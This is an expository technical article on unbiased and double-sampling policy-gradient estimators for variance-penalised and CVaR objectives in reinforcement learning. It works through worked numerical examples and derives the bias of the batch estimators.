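# Unbiased and Double-Sampling Policy Gradients for Variance and CVaR Objectives in Reinforcement Learning

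## What is a risk-sensitive objective, and how is a policy gradient estimated from episodes?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, repeating this until the episode ends. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It has adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network. The return G is the total reward of one episode, possibly with later rewards discounted. The policy and the environment are both random, so G varies between episodes even when θ is fixed. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts θ to maximize the mean return μ = E[G] and ignores everything else about the distribution of G.

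Often the rest of the distribution matters. Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, give the example of a commuter with an important early meeting, who may prefer a road that is slower on average but rarely suffers a huge delay. A risk-sensitive objective builds this preference into training. In its simplest form the agent maximises

μ − λ · risk(G),

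where the weight λ ≥ 0 fixes how much mean return the agent should give up for a given reduction in risk. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, list other versions for the case where the risk is the variance: maximise the mean under a cap on the variance, minimise the variance under a floor on the mean, or maximise the ratio of mean to standard deviation. The capped version leads back to the weighted sum, because the algorithms that Prashanth and Fu survey turn λ into a variable, raising it while the risk exceeds the cap and lowering it otherwise. Either way, training needs the gradient of the risk with respect to θ.

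### Measures of risk

Suppose a policy produces only five returns, −10, 4, 6, 8 and 12, all equally likely. Every expectation is then a plain average. The table uses a tail level of α = 0.4, so the worst 40% of returns are −10 and 4.

| Quantity | Definition | Value | Value after adding 5 to every return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (μ) | average return | 4 | 9 |
| Variance | average squared distance from μ | 56 | 56 |
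| Semivariance | the same average, with returns above μ counted as zero | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Mean deviation | average absolute distance from μ | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Gini deviation | half the average absolute difference between two independent returns | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Quantile, or value at risk | smallest x such that G ≤ x with probability at least α | 4 | 9 |
| CVaR (conditional value at risk) | average return over the worst fraction α | −3 | 2 |
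| CVaR deviation | μ minus CVaR | 7 | 7 |

The Gini deviation uses no centre and instead averages over the 25 ordered pairs of returns, including pairs in which the same value appears twice. The variance can be written similarly, as half the average *squared* difference between two independent returns, which again gives 56.

The last column separates two families of measures. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, distinguish them by how they respond when a constant is added to every return. Tail-risk measures, such as the quantile and CVaR, change by that constant. Measures of variability do not change, so no measure can belong to both families. CVaR deviation, the mean minus CVaR, is a measure of variability because the subtraction cancels the constant, even though it measures only the bad tail. Penalising it with weight λ means maximising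 (1 − λ)μ + λ·CVaR, which is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR when λ lies between 0 and 1.

The choice between the families matters because a variance penalty can lower the objective even when no episode gets worse. If the best return on the list rises from 12 to 22, CVaR stays at −3, but the mean rises only from 4 to 6 while the variance rises from 56 to 104. With λ = 0.05, the objective "mean minus λ times variance" falls from 1.2 to 0.8. The variance is also sensitive to units. Doubling every return doubles μ and the Gini deviation but quadruples the variance, so rescaling the rewards can change which policy is best unless λ changes too. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) argues that manufacturing and process control still favour the mean-variance objective because it has a single interpretable parameter and corresponds directly to engineers' notion of process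 variability.

### Why use gradients at all?

When only the mean matters and the environment is fully known, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the end of the episode, improving the decision at each state separately. A variance penalty breaks this procedure, as in this two-step example adapted from *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011). The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent may then take or decline a second reward of 1. Always taking it gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Taking it only after a first reward of 0 gives a total of exactly 1 every time. When the penalty weight λ is above 2, the second policy scores higher, so the best action at the second step depends on the first reward, and an agent that has already received 1 should decline the second reward.

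Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Their proof uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. With probability one half, the episode stops at once with a return of zero. Otherwise the agent passes through one state for each integer, where it either adds that integer to the return or subtracts it. The variance can be zero only if the return is always zero, which requires the integers to split into two groups with equal sums. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also found algorithms that run in reasonable time when the rewards are small integers and the policy can see the reward accumulated so far. But for problems in which an episode runs until it reaches a goal, *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*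 (2022) proved that deciding whether any policy can raise the mean minus λ times the variance to a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP.

A related obstacle affects policy iteration, the standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. As Petrik and Ghavamzadeh explain, if one policy has a higher expected return than another from every state, it keeps that advantage when both are preceded by the same action. Sobel showed in 1982 that variance lacks this property, called monotonicity. An equation for the variance exists, but using it to improve a policy one step at a time may not lead to the best policy. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) described an efficient method for the variance of accumulated reward over a finite horizon as still missing from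 the literature.

Gradient methods start from some θ and repeatedly move it in the direction that improves the objective. They need only sampled episodes, but at best they reach a local optimum.

### The gradient of an expectation

Write P(τ) for the probability of an episode τ under the current policy, and let h be any fixed function of the return. Then

E[h(G)] = Σ P(τ) h(G(τ)),

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. Only P(τ) depends on θ. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, differentiating gives

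∇E[h(G)] = Σ P(τ) h(G(τ)) ∇log P(τ) = E[h(G) S],

where S = ∇log P(τ) is the score of the episode. P(τ) is a product of the probability of the starting state, the probabilities of the actions and the probabilities of the transitions between states. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action probabilities depend on θ, so S is simply the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions taken. The agent can therefore compute S without knowing how its environment works.

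The right-hand side is an average over episodes, so h(G) times S from a single episode equals the true gradient on average. Setting h(G) = G gives the usual policy gradient, and h(G) = G² gives the gradient of the mean squared return. The derivation requires h to be a fixed function that the agent can evaluate. Variance and CVaR don't meet this requirement because variance involves μ and CVaR involves a quantile, both of which are unknown and change with θ.

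Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. It goes left with probability 1/4 and receives 10, or goes right and receives 2. Let θ be the log-odds of going left. The score is 3/4 after going left and −1/4 after going right, so a single episode gives an estimate of 7.5 or −0.5. The expected value of the estimate is (1/4)(7.5) + (3/4)(−0.5) = 1.5, which is exactly the true gradient of the mean, although neither possible estimate is close to it.

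The estimates can be much less noisy at no cost in bias. The probabilities of all episodes sum to one whatever θ is, so

E[S] = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) = ∇ Σ P(τ) = ∇1 = 0.

It follows that E[(G − c)S] = E[GS] for any constant c, called a baseline. In the left-right example, subtracting the mean return, c = 4, changes the two estimates to 4.5 and 0.5. Their average is still 1.5, but their variance drops from 12 to 3. *Collective is different* (2025), a paper on self-organised patterning, derives the constant that minimises the noise, which for the mean return is E[G‖S‖²] / E[‖S‖²]. In this example the constant is 8, and both estimates become exactly 1.5. Some noise generally remains in problems with more than two outcomes. The argument depends on c being constant. If an algorithm computes c from the same return it adjusts, c and S may be correlated, and E[cS] may not be zero.

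### Bias, consistency and noise

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) describes the properties that matter in an estimator. An unbiased estimator equals the true value on average over many repetitions at the given sample size. A consistent estimator approaches the true value as the sample grows. An estimator's noise is its variance across repetitions. Unbiased gradients guarantee that stochastic optimisation converges under standard conditions, and low noise allows larger steps and faster training. The paper adds that biased estimators can be useful but need more care.

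An estimator can be both consistent and biased. For the earlier five-value distribution, μ = 4, so μ² = 16. The obvious way to estimate μ² is to average the returns of a batch of n independent episodes and square the result. This is called a plug-in estimator because it uses the batch mean in place of the unknown μ. Its expected value is μ² + Var(G)/n = 16 + 56/n, which is 72 for one episode, 27.2 for five and 16.56 for a hundred.

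A batch of episodes allows less biased estimates of μ² than a single episode does. Squaring each return and then averaging the squares still gives 72 on average, however many episodes the batch contains, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. Averaging the returns first and then squaring the result gives a bias that shrinks as the number of episodes n grows. With a batch of just two independent episodes, the product of the two returns is an unbiased estimate, since its average is μ · μ = 16.

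### Where "double sampling" comes from

This trick of multiplying independent draws got its name in a different part of reinforcement learning, where the goal is to learn a value function. A value function estimates the expected return from each state onwards. If it is correct, the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the (discounted) expected value of the next state. The difference between the two sides is called the Bellman error, and one way to learn the value function is to minimise the square of this error.

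The discrepancy contains an expectation over next states, and it is squared after the expectation is taken. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a next state worth 0 or one worth 10, with no immediate reward and no discounting. The state's correct value is 5, which gives a true error of zero. But a single sampled next state gives an error of +5 or −5, so the squared error is always 25. This excess is the variance of the next state's value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same term in general, multiplied by the square of the discount factor. An algorithm that minimises the sampled square will therefore tend to pull the estimates 0 and 10 towards each other, although both are correct. With two independently sampled next states, the product of the two errors is +25 or −25 with equal probability, so it averages to zero, the correct squared error.

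*Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularizaton* (2022) traces the double-sampling issue to Baird's work of 1995. In practice, the second draw is hard to get. As Zhu and Ying explained in *Borrowing From the Future* (2019), an agent learning from experience usually sees only one next state because it cannot return to the same state and repeat the action. A simulator that can restart from any state solves this, but *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out that nobody can build one from logged data. In a deterministic environment the problem disappears, because a second draw would be identical to the first.

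Researchers on risk later borrowed the term "double sampling" for the variance penalty, whose gradient contains the product of μ and ∇μ. *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2018) treated the need for two different episodes as a reason to reformulate the objective. Luo and colleagues think this obstacle is overstated. Sampling two next states from the same point requires a simulator that can restart mid-episode, whereas sampling two independent episodes only requires running the same policy again from the start.

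## Why does a variance penalty need two independent episodes?

The variance of the return is the mean squared return minus the square of the mean return, Var(G) = E[G²] − μ². The gradients of E[G²] and μ are E[G²S] and E[GS], as before, so the chain rule gives

∇Var(G) = E[G²S] − 2 E[G] E[GS].

One episode is enough for the first term, because G²S is an unbiased estimate of E[G²S]. The second term is harder to estimate because it multiplies two expectations. An agent with a single episode can only multiply G by GS, and the expected value of that product is E[G²S] rather than E[G]E[GS]. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) derived this formula for episodic tasks in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*. They noted that if the agent knew μ, (G² − 2μG)S from one episode would be unbiased. Without μ, they wrote, a single episode cannot give an unbiased estimate of the product,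 for much the same reason that a single observation cannot give an estimate of a variance. The expected value of anything computed from one episode is linear in the probabilities of the possible episodes, whereas the product is quadratic in them. The same kind of argument applies to other risk measures.

The gradient also has a second form, which is more useful for finding remedies. Since E[S] = 0, adding μ²E[S] changes nothing, and so

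∇Var(G) = E[(G − μ)²S].

This is the covariance between the squared deviation of the return and the score. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) compares two ways of estimating a covariance without bias. Subtracting sample means requires at least two observations, but one observation is enough if the true mean of either variable is known. The mean of the score is known to be zero, so one episode is enough for the ordinary policy gradient, which is the covariance of G and S. One episode is not enough for the variance penalty, because the squared deviation depends on the unknown mean return μ.

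### What a small batch does to the estimate

Suppose the agent collects n independent episodes with returns G₁, …, Gₙ and scores S₁, …, Sₙ. The obvious plug-in estimate replaces each of the three expectations with its batch average:

(1/n) Σ Gᵢ²Sᵢ − 2 · [(1/n) Σ Gⱼ] · [(1/n) Σ GᵢSᵢ].

Multiplying out the two brackets produces n² terms of the form Gⱼ · GᵢSᵢ, each divided by n². In n(n − 1) of them the two episodes are different, so the term averages to E[G]E[GS], as it should. In the other n terms an episode meets itself, and the average is E[G²S]. The bias of the whole estimate is therefore

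−(2/n) (E[G²S] − E[G]E[GS]).

With few episodes, this bias can reverse the sign of the average gradient estimate. In a small example, an agent receives a return G of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and p is the parameter. The variance is p(1 − p), so the true gradient is 1 − 2p, which is 0.5 at p = 0.25. The score S is 1/p = 4 after a return of 1 and −1/(1 − p) = −4/3 after a return of 0. Both E[G²S] and E[GS] equal 1, so the bias with n episodes is −(2/n)(1 − 0.25) = −1.5/n. The plug-in estimate therefore averages −1 with one episode, −0.25 with two, 0.35 with ten and 0.47 with fifty.

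With one or two episodes, the average estimate has the wrong sign. Reducing the variance requires lowering p, but following these estimates would raise it towards 0.5, where the variance is greatest. With three episodes, the average is exactly zero. Larger batches narrow the range of p in which the sign is wrong but don't eliminate it. With ten episodes, the sign is still wrong whenever p lies between 0.444 and 0.5.

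It is possible to say what the agent is optimising instead. Since E[G²S] = ∇Var(G) + 2μ∇μ, the average of the plug-in estimate equals

(1 − 2/n) ∇Var(G) − (2/n) μ∇μ,

which is the gradient of (1 − 2/n)Var(G) − μ²/n. An agent that means to maximise μ − λVar(G) is therefore maximising μ + (λ/n)μ² − λ(1 − 2/n)Var(G). With two episodes per batch the variance drops out altogether, and what remains is a bonus for moving the mean return away from zero. If returns are positive, this may go unnoticed, since the bonus pushes in the same direction as the ordinary objective. If returns are negative, as in tasks that charge the agent for every step, the bonus pushes the mean down, and it outweighs the ordinary objective once μ falls below −n/(2λ). With ten episodes and λ = 0.1 that threshold is −50. An untrained agent in a maze that costs 1 per step could easily be below it.

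This bias shrinks as the batch grows. By contrast, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out that more data does not reduce the double-sampling bias in value learning. A batch of episodes already contains independent copies of the return, so the plug-in estimate is biased only because it also multiplies terms from the same episode together.

### Splitting the batch

The most direct remedy is to use some episodes to estimate E[G] and others to estimate E[GS]. The two averages are then independent, so their product is unbiased. The first term, E[G²S], can still use the whole batch. Luo, Liu and colleagues did this for the variance method in the experiments in *An Alternative to Variance* (2023), using n/2 episodes for the mean and n/2 for its gradient. Luo and colleagues divided the batch at random whenever a gradient required double sampling in their 2025 comparison of nine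 measures of variability.

Splitting the episodes into two halves is simple and works for any product of two expectations, but the estimate is noisier because each factor is estimated from only half of the data. The estimate also depends on how the episodes are divided, which is arbitrary.

### Leaving one episode out

The second form of the gradient, E[(G − μ)²S], suggests a way to use every episode. For episode i, let Mᵢ be the leave-one-out mean, the average return of the other n − 1 episodes. The estimate is

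(1/n) Σ (Gᵢ − Mᵢ)² Sᵢ.

To see that it is unbiased, expand the square for one episode:

E[(Gᵢ − Mᵢ)²Sᵢ] = E[Gᵢ²Sᵢ] − 2E[MᵢGᵢSᵢ] + E[Mᵢ²Sᵢ].

Mᵢ contains nothing from episode i, so it is independent of both Gᵢ and Sᵢ. The middle expectation therefore factors into E[Mᵢ]E[GᵢSᵢ] = μE[GS], as required, and the last one factors into E[Mᵢ²]E[S]. Because Mᵢ is only an estimate of the mean, E[Mᵢ²] exceeds μ² by Var(G)/(n − 1). This excess would bias an estimate of the variance itself, but it doesn't bias the gradient because it is multiplied by E[S] = 0. The remaining terms, E[G²S] − 2μE[GS], equal the true gradient for every n ≥ 2.

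An agent can estimate the gradient of the full objective μ − λVar(G) in the same pass over the data by giving episode i the weight (Gᵢ − Mᵢ) − λ(Gᵢ − Mᵢ)². This requires no second batch or extra scores.

Many programs would more naturally subtract the ordinary batch mean, which includes episode i. Including the episode moves the mean towards it, so its distance from the batch mean is (n − 1)/n times its distance from the leave-one-out mean. Each squared distance, and therefore the whole estimate, is multiplied by ((n − 1)/n)². This holds exactly for every batch, so including the episode shrinks the expected gradient without changing its direction. The factor is 0.25 for two episodes, 0.81 for ten and 0.96 for fifty, and multiplying the estimate by (n/(n − 1))² removes the bias.

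*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, gives the corresponding result for the ordinary policy gradient, which shrinks by (n − 1)/n when the baseline includes the episode's own return. If an algorithm uses the ordinary batch mean for both parts of the objective, the two factors partly cancel, and the variance penalty is too weak relative to the mean return by a factor of only (n − 1)/n. With ten episodes, this is equivalent to making λ 10% smaller, which hardly matters to anyone who chooses λ by trial and error. It matters more when someone reuses a value of λ with a different batch size, especially if one of the batches is very small.

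### Pairs of episodes

With n = 2, each leave-one-out mean is simply the other return, and the estimate becomes

½ (G₁ − G₂)² (S₁ + S₂).

We get the same expression by differentiating Gini's formula, in which the variance is half the average squared difference between two independent returns. The probability of a pair of independent episodes is the product of their probabilities, so the score of the pair is the sum of their scores, S₁ + S₂.

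A larger batch of n episodes contains n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, and averaging the expression over all of them gives a U-statistic. It estimates products of expectations without bias because it combines only distinct observations. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) traces the technique to Hoeffding in 1948 and uses a sum over triples of episodes to estimate a more complicated product, so it needs at least three episodes.

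With more than two episodes, the average over pairs (a U-statistic) and the leave-one-out estimate are both unbiased but differ. The U-statistic weights each score Sᵢ by the average squared distance between its return and the other returns. This weight equals (Gᵢ − Mᵢ)² plus the variance of the other returns around their own mean. That variance is independent of Sᵢ, so it contributes nothing on average, but it is positive for every episode and can add noise.

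### Comparing the noise

The table gives exact values for batches of ten in the 0/1 example, where the true gradient is 0.5. The last column adds 10 to both returns, which leaves the true gradient unchanged.

| Estimate | Average, returns 0 and 1 | Standard deviation, returns 0 and 1 | Standard deviation, returns 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentred plug-in | 0.35 | 0.21 | 78 |
| Batch split into two fives | 0.5 | 0.30 | 178 |
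| Average over all possible splits | 0.5 | 0.22 | 77 |
| U-statistic over all pairs | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Batch mean including the episode | 0.405 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With returns of 0 and 1, a single split gives the noisiest estimate, with about 3.6 times the variance of the leave-one-out estimate from the same ten episodes. Including each episode in its own mean reduces the variance further but adds a bias of almost 0.1. The two centred estimates have nearly the same root mean squared error, 0.159 with the episode included and 0.157 with it left out, so the choice between them makes little difference.

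Halmos (1946) proved in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation* that the unbiased estimate with the least variance treats all observations symmetrically. A split estimate does not, because it uses different episodes for different purposes. Averaging it over every possible split, instead of using one, makes it symmetric without changing its expected value or increasing its variance.

Halmos also proved that the symmetric unbiased estimate is unique for any family of distributions that includes every purely discontinuous one. The table can have three symmetric unbiased estimates because policy gradients don't satisfy this condition, since the score has mean zero under every policy. Adding any number computed from the other episodes to the weight on Sᵢ therefore keeps the estimate unbiased. The average over all splits, the U-statistic and the leave-one-out estimate differ only in this number, which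 acts as a baseline, so symmetry alone doesn't determine which of them is best.

Which baseline works best depends on the distribution of returns. If the returns are normally distributed and the policy parameter is their standard deviation, currently equal to 1, then for large batches the U-statistic has a variance of about 96/n and the leave-one-out estimate about 74/n. Subtracting the variance of the other returns from each squared distance lowers the leave-one-out figure to 56/n, and subtracting five times that variance, the best multiple in this case, lowers it to 24/n. In the 0/1 example at p = 0.25, however, subtracting the variance quadruples the noise of the leave-one-out estimate in large batches. The leave-one-out estimate is a sensible default, but it isn't guaranteed to have the lowest variance.

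Another standard way to reduce noise is to ignore rewards the agent received before an action, but this only partly works for variance. It works for the mean return because the action could not have affected earlier rewards. But suppose the agent earns A before an action and B afterwards. The squared return is A² + 2AB + B², and only A² can be dropped, because the 2AB term makes the effect of later rewards on the variance depend on A.

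### Adding a constant and changing the scale

Adding a constant k to every return shifts Gᵢ and Mᵢ equally, so Gᵢ − Mᵢ does not change. The centred estimates are therefore unchanged in every batch, as they should be, since the variance does not change either.

Adding k to every return does shift the average of the uncentred plug-in estimate, by −(2k/n)∇μ, which has the same effect as increasing the weight on the mean return by 2λk/n. In the 0/1 example with ten episodes, adding 10 to both returns moves the average from 0.35 to −1.65, and subtracting 10 moves it to 2.35. A designer who adds a seemingly harmless constant bonus to every episode would therefore change how cautious the trained agent becomes.

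Splitting the batch prevents this change in the average but not the extra noise. Even with a known mean, the uncentred weight on each score is G² − 2μG, which equals (G − μ)² − μ². The −μ² term multiplies the score by a constant, which has no effect on average but adds noise in proportion to μ². This noise is why the estimate in the table has a standard deviation of 178 when its expected value is 0.5. Such an estimate can be too noisy to use even though it is unbiased, and subtracting the mean before squaring removes the −μ² term.

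In their 2023 paper, Luo and colleagues trained agents in a maze where every step gives a reward of −1 and the shorter route passes through a square with a random reward of −15, −1 or 13. A longer route avoids this square and has zero variance. With a reward of 20 for reaching the goal, the variance method with split batches of 50 episodes performed well. When they raised the goal reward to 40, its performance fell, although the safe route still had zero variance. Two other variance methods, which track or replace the mean instead of splitting the batch, also did worse. Luo and colleagues attributed this to the squared return in the gradient, which makes the estimate sensitive to the numerical size of the returns, and said the problem is inherent in every method that has to compute ∇E[G²].

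The problem is only partly inherent, because the leave-one-out estimate estimates the same gradient but is unaffected by a constant added to every return. The maze experiment did not test a centred version, so its results cannot separate the faults of the variance as an objective from those of the particular estimates. The change of reward was also not a pure shift. Episodes that reached the 100-step limit never received the goal reward, so raising it widened the gap between successful and failed episodes and increased the actual variance for an agent that sometimes fails.

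The later comparison by Luo and colleagues suggests that centring would not have solved the whole problem, because squaring gives large deviations a lot of influence even after centring. They measured gradient noise during training in a similar maze and found that variance and semivariance were far noisier than the other measures. Their variance estimate used raw squared returns and a split batch, whereas their Gini deviation estimate compared every episode with all the others, which gave the Gini deviation an advantage. But their semivariance estimate did use distances from the leave-one-out mean and was still among the noisiest.

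Even after centring, the variance gradient depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the variance gradient by c² but the mean gradient only by c. If a designer divides λ by c to compensate, the whole objective is scaled by c, which is equivalent to changing the step size. The noise relative to the true gradient stays the same, so rescaling rewards does not help reduce it.

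### Does double sampling need a simulator?

The disagreement over how serious an obstacle the second episode is goes back to *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, which makes two claims. The stronger is that an unbiased estimate of μ∇μ requires a model of the environment that can supply at least two next states for the same state and action. The weaker, which it attributes to earlier work, is that the estimate requires two different episodes. Luo and colleagues rejected the stronger claim in 2023.

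The leave-one-out proof assumes only that the episodes are independent and come from the same policy. The stronger claim, that the agent needs a simulator or a reset, does not hold even in the setting of the paper that makes it. In that paper, an episode is the experience between consecutive visits to a particular state that the agent keeps revisiting. One continuous run therefore supplies many episodes, which are independent as long as the policy stays fixed.

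A drawback of double sampling is that the policy must stay fixed for at least two episodes per update. The algorithm in that paper updates the policy after every episode, so two successive episodes come from different policies. To keep learning from each episode immediately, Tamar and colleagues used a running estimate of the mean instead, which has its own sources of error. The drawback only affects how often the policy can be updated, and most current policy-gradient methods collect a batch before each update anyway.

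The obstacle is greater when the agent cannot run its current policy. *Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularizaton*, a paper on learning from logged data, calls the variance gradient impractical because of double sampling. A log may well contain many independent episodes, but an older policy produced them. In principle, the agent can correct for this by weighting each episode by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Both factors of the product then need the correction. If the ratios are exact, the leave-one-out estimate remains unbiased, but the ratios can become extremely large. Luo and colleagues used such ratios to reuse a batch for several updates and capped them to limit the noise, acknowledging that the cap introduces bias.

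A different difficulty arises in actor-critic methods, which use learned value functions to judge individual actions instead of waiting for complete returns. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, derived the variance gradient using value functions for tasks with discounted rewards and no fixed end. In this setting, the gradient of the mean squared return contains the gradient of the value function at every state, not only at the starting state. It also weights states by the square of the discount factor, whereas the gradient of the mean uses the discount factor itself, so the two gradients require different sampling distributions. They therefore used perturbation methods, which still need two runs per update, but in order to compare the current policy with a slightly altered one.

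Vijayan and Prashanth (2022), in *A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures*, cited this result as evidence that the score-based method is not viable for the mean-variance objective. That conclusion is too broad for the tasks they study, in which every episode ends. G²S from a complete episode is an unbiased estimate of ∇E[G²], with or without discounting, and it requires no value function. The difficulty comes from the state-by-state formula. Their own method also needs many episodes. For each update, it picks several random directions, shifts the policy both ways along each one, and runs a new batch of episodes for every shifted policy, though a second version of the algorithm reuses episodes from one separate policy.

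Changing the objective can also remove the need for a second episode. Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Expected Quadratic Utility Maximization*, describe double sampling as a serious computational problem and propose minimising E[(ζ − G)²] instead, where ζ is a target return that the designer chooses in advance. Since ζ is a known constant, (ζ − G)² is a fixed function of the return, and one episode gives an unbiased gradient estimate. This objective equals (ζ − μ)² + Var(G), so it penalises variance while pulling the mean towards the target.

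If ζ is at least as high as any mean return the agent can achieve, the best policy is efficient, meaning that no other policy has a higher mean without more variance, or less variance without a lower mean. If ζ is too low, the objective penalises the agent for exceeding the target, and the resulting policy may not be efficient. Kato and colleagues suggest checking that the average return stays below ζ during training. The target also brings back the sensitivity to constant shifts in the return that centring removes, since adding k to every return requires adding k to ζ. An agent that can collect even two episodes per update can instead use the leave-one-out estimate, which keeps the original objective and needs no target.

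## Why is the CVaR gradient biased, and by how much?

The variance gradient depends on one unknown number, the mean return μ, and a second independent episode is enough to avoid bias from estimating it. CVaR depends on the quantile q, the return below which a fraction α of episodes fall. The quantile is harder to handle because it determines which episodes count toward CVaR, and it changes with the policy.

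### Deriving the gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient in the form that most later work uses. Suppose the return has a continuous distribution with density f(x), which depends on the policy parameters θ. CVaR is then an integral over the tail:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ x f(x) dx, taken over all x ≤ q.

A change in θ affects this integral by changing the density inside the tail and by moving the boundary q. Differentiating gives one term for each effect:

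∇CVaR = (1/α) [ ∫ x ∇f(x) dx + q f(q) ∇q ].

The boundary term is awkward because it contains the density at the quantile and the gradient of the quantile, and the agent knows neither. But the probability below q equals α whatever θ is, so the derivative of that probability must be zero:

∫ ∇f(x) dx + f(q) ∇q = 0.

Replacing f(q)∇q in the boundary term with −∫∇f(x) dx gives

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (x − q) ∇f(x) dx = E[(G − q)S | G ≤ q].

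The last step uses ∇f = f ∇log f, as in the ordinary policy gradient. The agent can't compute ∇log f for the return, but it can use the score S of the whole episode instead, because the average of S over episodes with the same return equals ∇log f at that return.

The weight G − q is never positive, so following the gradient makes the worst episodes less likely. The effect is stronger for episodes whose returns are further below the quantile, and an episode exactly at the quantile contributes nothing.

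If the agent knew q, it could get an unbiased estimate of the gradient from a single episode by using (G − q)S/α when the return is at most q and zero otherwise. *Estimation, Sensitivity Analysis, and Optimization of Distortion Risk Measures via Simulation* (Cao, Hu and Hu, 2026) proves a similar, more general result for the value of risk measures that reweight outcomes by rank. Such a measure equals the expectation of a fixed function of a few independent outcomes and the true quantiles exactly when the reweighting function is piecewise polynomial. CVaR needs only one outcome. The bias in CVaR training therefore comes entirely from not knowing the quantile.

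### Why the baseline has to be the quantile

In the ordinary policy gradient, the agent can subtract any constant from the return because scores average to zero over all episodes. They don't average to zero within the tail, since changing the policy can move probability into or out of it. The derivation above shows that

E[S | G ≤ q] = −f(q)∇q/α.

Subtracting some other number b from the returns in the tail, instead of q, therefore adds an error of

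(b − q) f(q) ∇q / α.

The error is zero only if b equals q or if the quantile does not respond to the policy.

Tamar and colleagues give an example in which returns are normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and α is 0.5. Raising θ by one raises every return by one, so the true gradient is 1. With no baseline at all, the expected estimate is 1 − 0.8θ, which has the wrong sign once θ exceeds about 1.25. Most returns in the tail are then positive, so the agent makes bad episodes more likely. (The paper's appendix has the sign of this error reversed, which puts the failure at θ below −1.25.)

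The mean return, a common baseline in ordinary training, doesn't work either. With normal returns and α = 0.1, it makes the gradient 3.2 times too large with respect to the mean and 2.6 times too large with respect to the standard deviation, so the update's direction changes as well as its length. More episodes do not help. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that the estimate may be inconsistent, with unbounded bias, unless the baseline is a consistent estimate of the quantile.

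This is a problem for algorithms that use a critic, a learned value function used as the baseline in each state. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) says that existing CVaR methods either omit the critic or accept a biased gradient to reduce noise.

The restriction applies only to a baseline that the agent subtracts from tail episodes alone. For a known q, the weight is (G − q)/α in the tail and zero elsewhere, so it is a fixed function of the return. The agent can subtract any constant from this weight if it does so for every episode, including those outside the tail. For the same reason, a critic that predicts this weight instead of the return would be a valid baseline.

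Greenberg and colleagues also found a setting where the problem disappears. Their agent faces a random task, such as driving in particular weather and traffic, and maximises its average return over the worst fraction of tasks. The policy affects how well the agent does in each task, but not how often the task occurs. A policy change therefore moves no probability across the boundary of the tail, and any baseline is allowed. Their proof assumes that the tasks in the tail are known. In practice the algorithm must estimate them from a limited number of episodes per task, so some selection error remains.

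### The batch estimator

Since q is unknown, Tamar and colleagues replace it with the empirical quantile q̂ of the batch. This is the k-th smallest of the n returns, where k is αn rounded up. The gradient estimate is

(1/(αn)) Σ (Gᵢ − q̂) Sᵢ, summed over the episodes with Gᵢ ≤ q̂.

This is still the standard estimator. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from the same formula.

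Tamar and colleagues proved that the estimator is consistent and that its bias is at most of order n^(−1/2). They assume bounded, continuously distributed returns, bounded scores, a return density that is continuous and positive at the quantile, and some further smoothness. Their proof splits the bias into a part that shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and a part caused by the error in q̂. They bound the second part using the average *absolute* error of q̂, which is of order n^(−1/2). This bound is pessimistic because q̂ is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors largely cancel in the average gradient.

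We can calculate the average exactly. Suppose we know q̂. The k − 1 returns below it are then independent draws from the part of the distribution that lies below q̂. On average, each of them contributes the true CVaR gradient for a slightly different tail level U, which is the fraction of the whole distribution below q̂. The k-th episode contributes nothing because its weight is zero. The average of the estimate is therefore

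((k − 1)/(αn)) · E[∇CVaR at level U].

When αn is a whole number, the factor in front is 1 − 1/(αn). With five episodes in the tail, for example, it shrinks the gradient by 20%.

The other source of bias is that U is not exactly α. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, U has a mean of 0.099 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If the CVaR gradient varies smoothly with the tail level, the deviations above and below α nearly cancel. Under the continuity conditions that Tamar and colleagues assume, the total bias falls faster than n^(−1/2). If the gradient of the quantile also varies smoothly with the tail level around α, the bias is of order 1/n.

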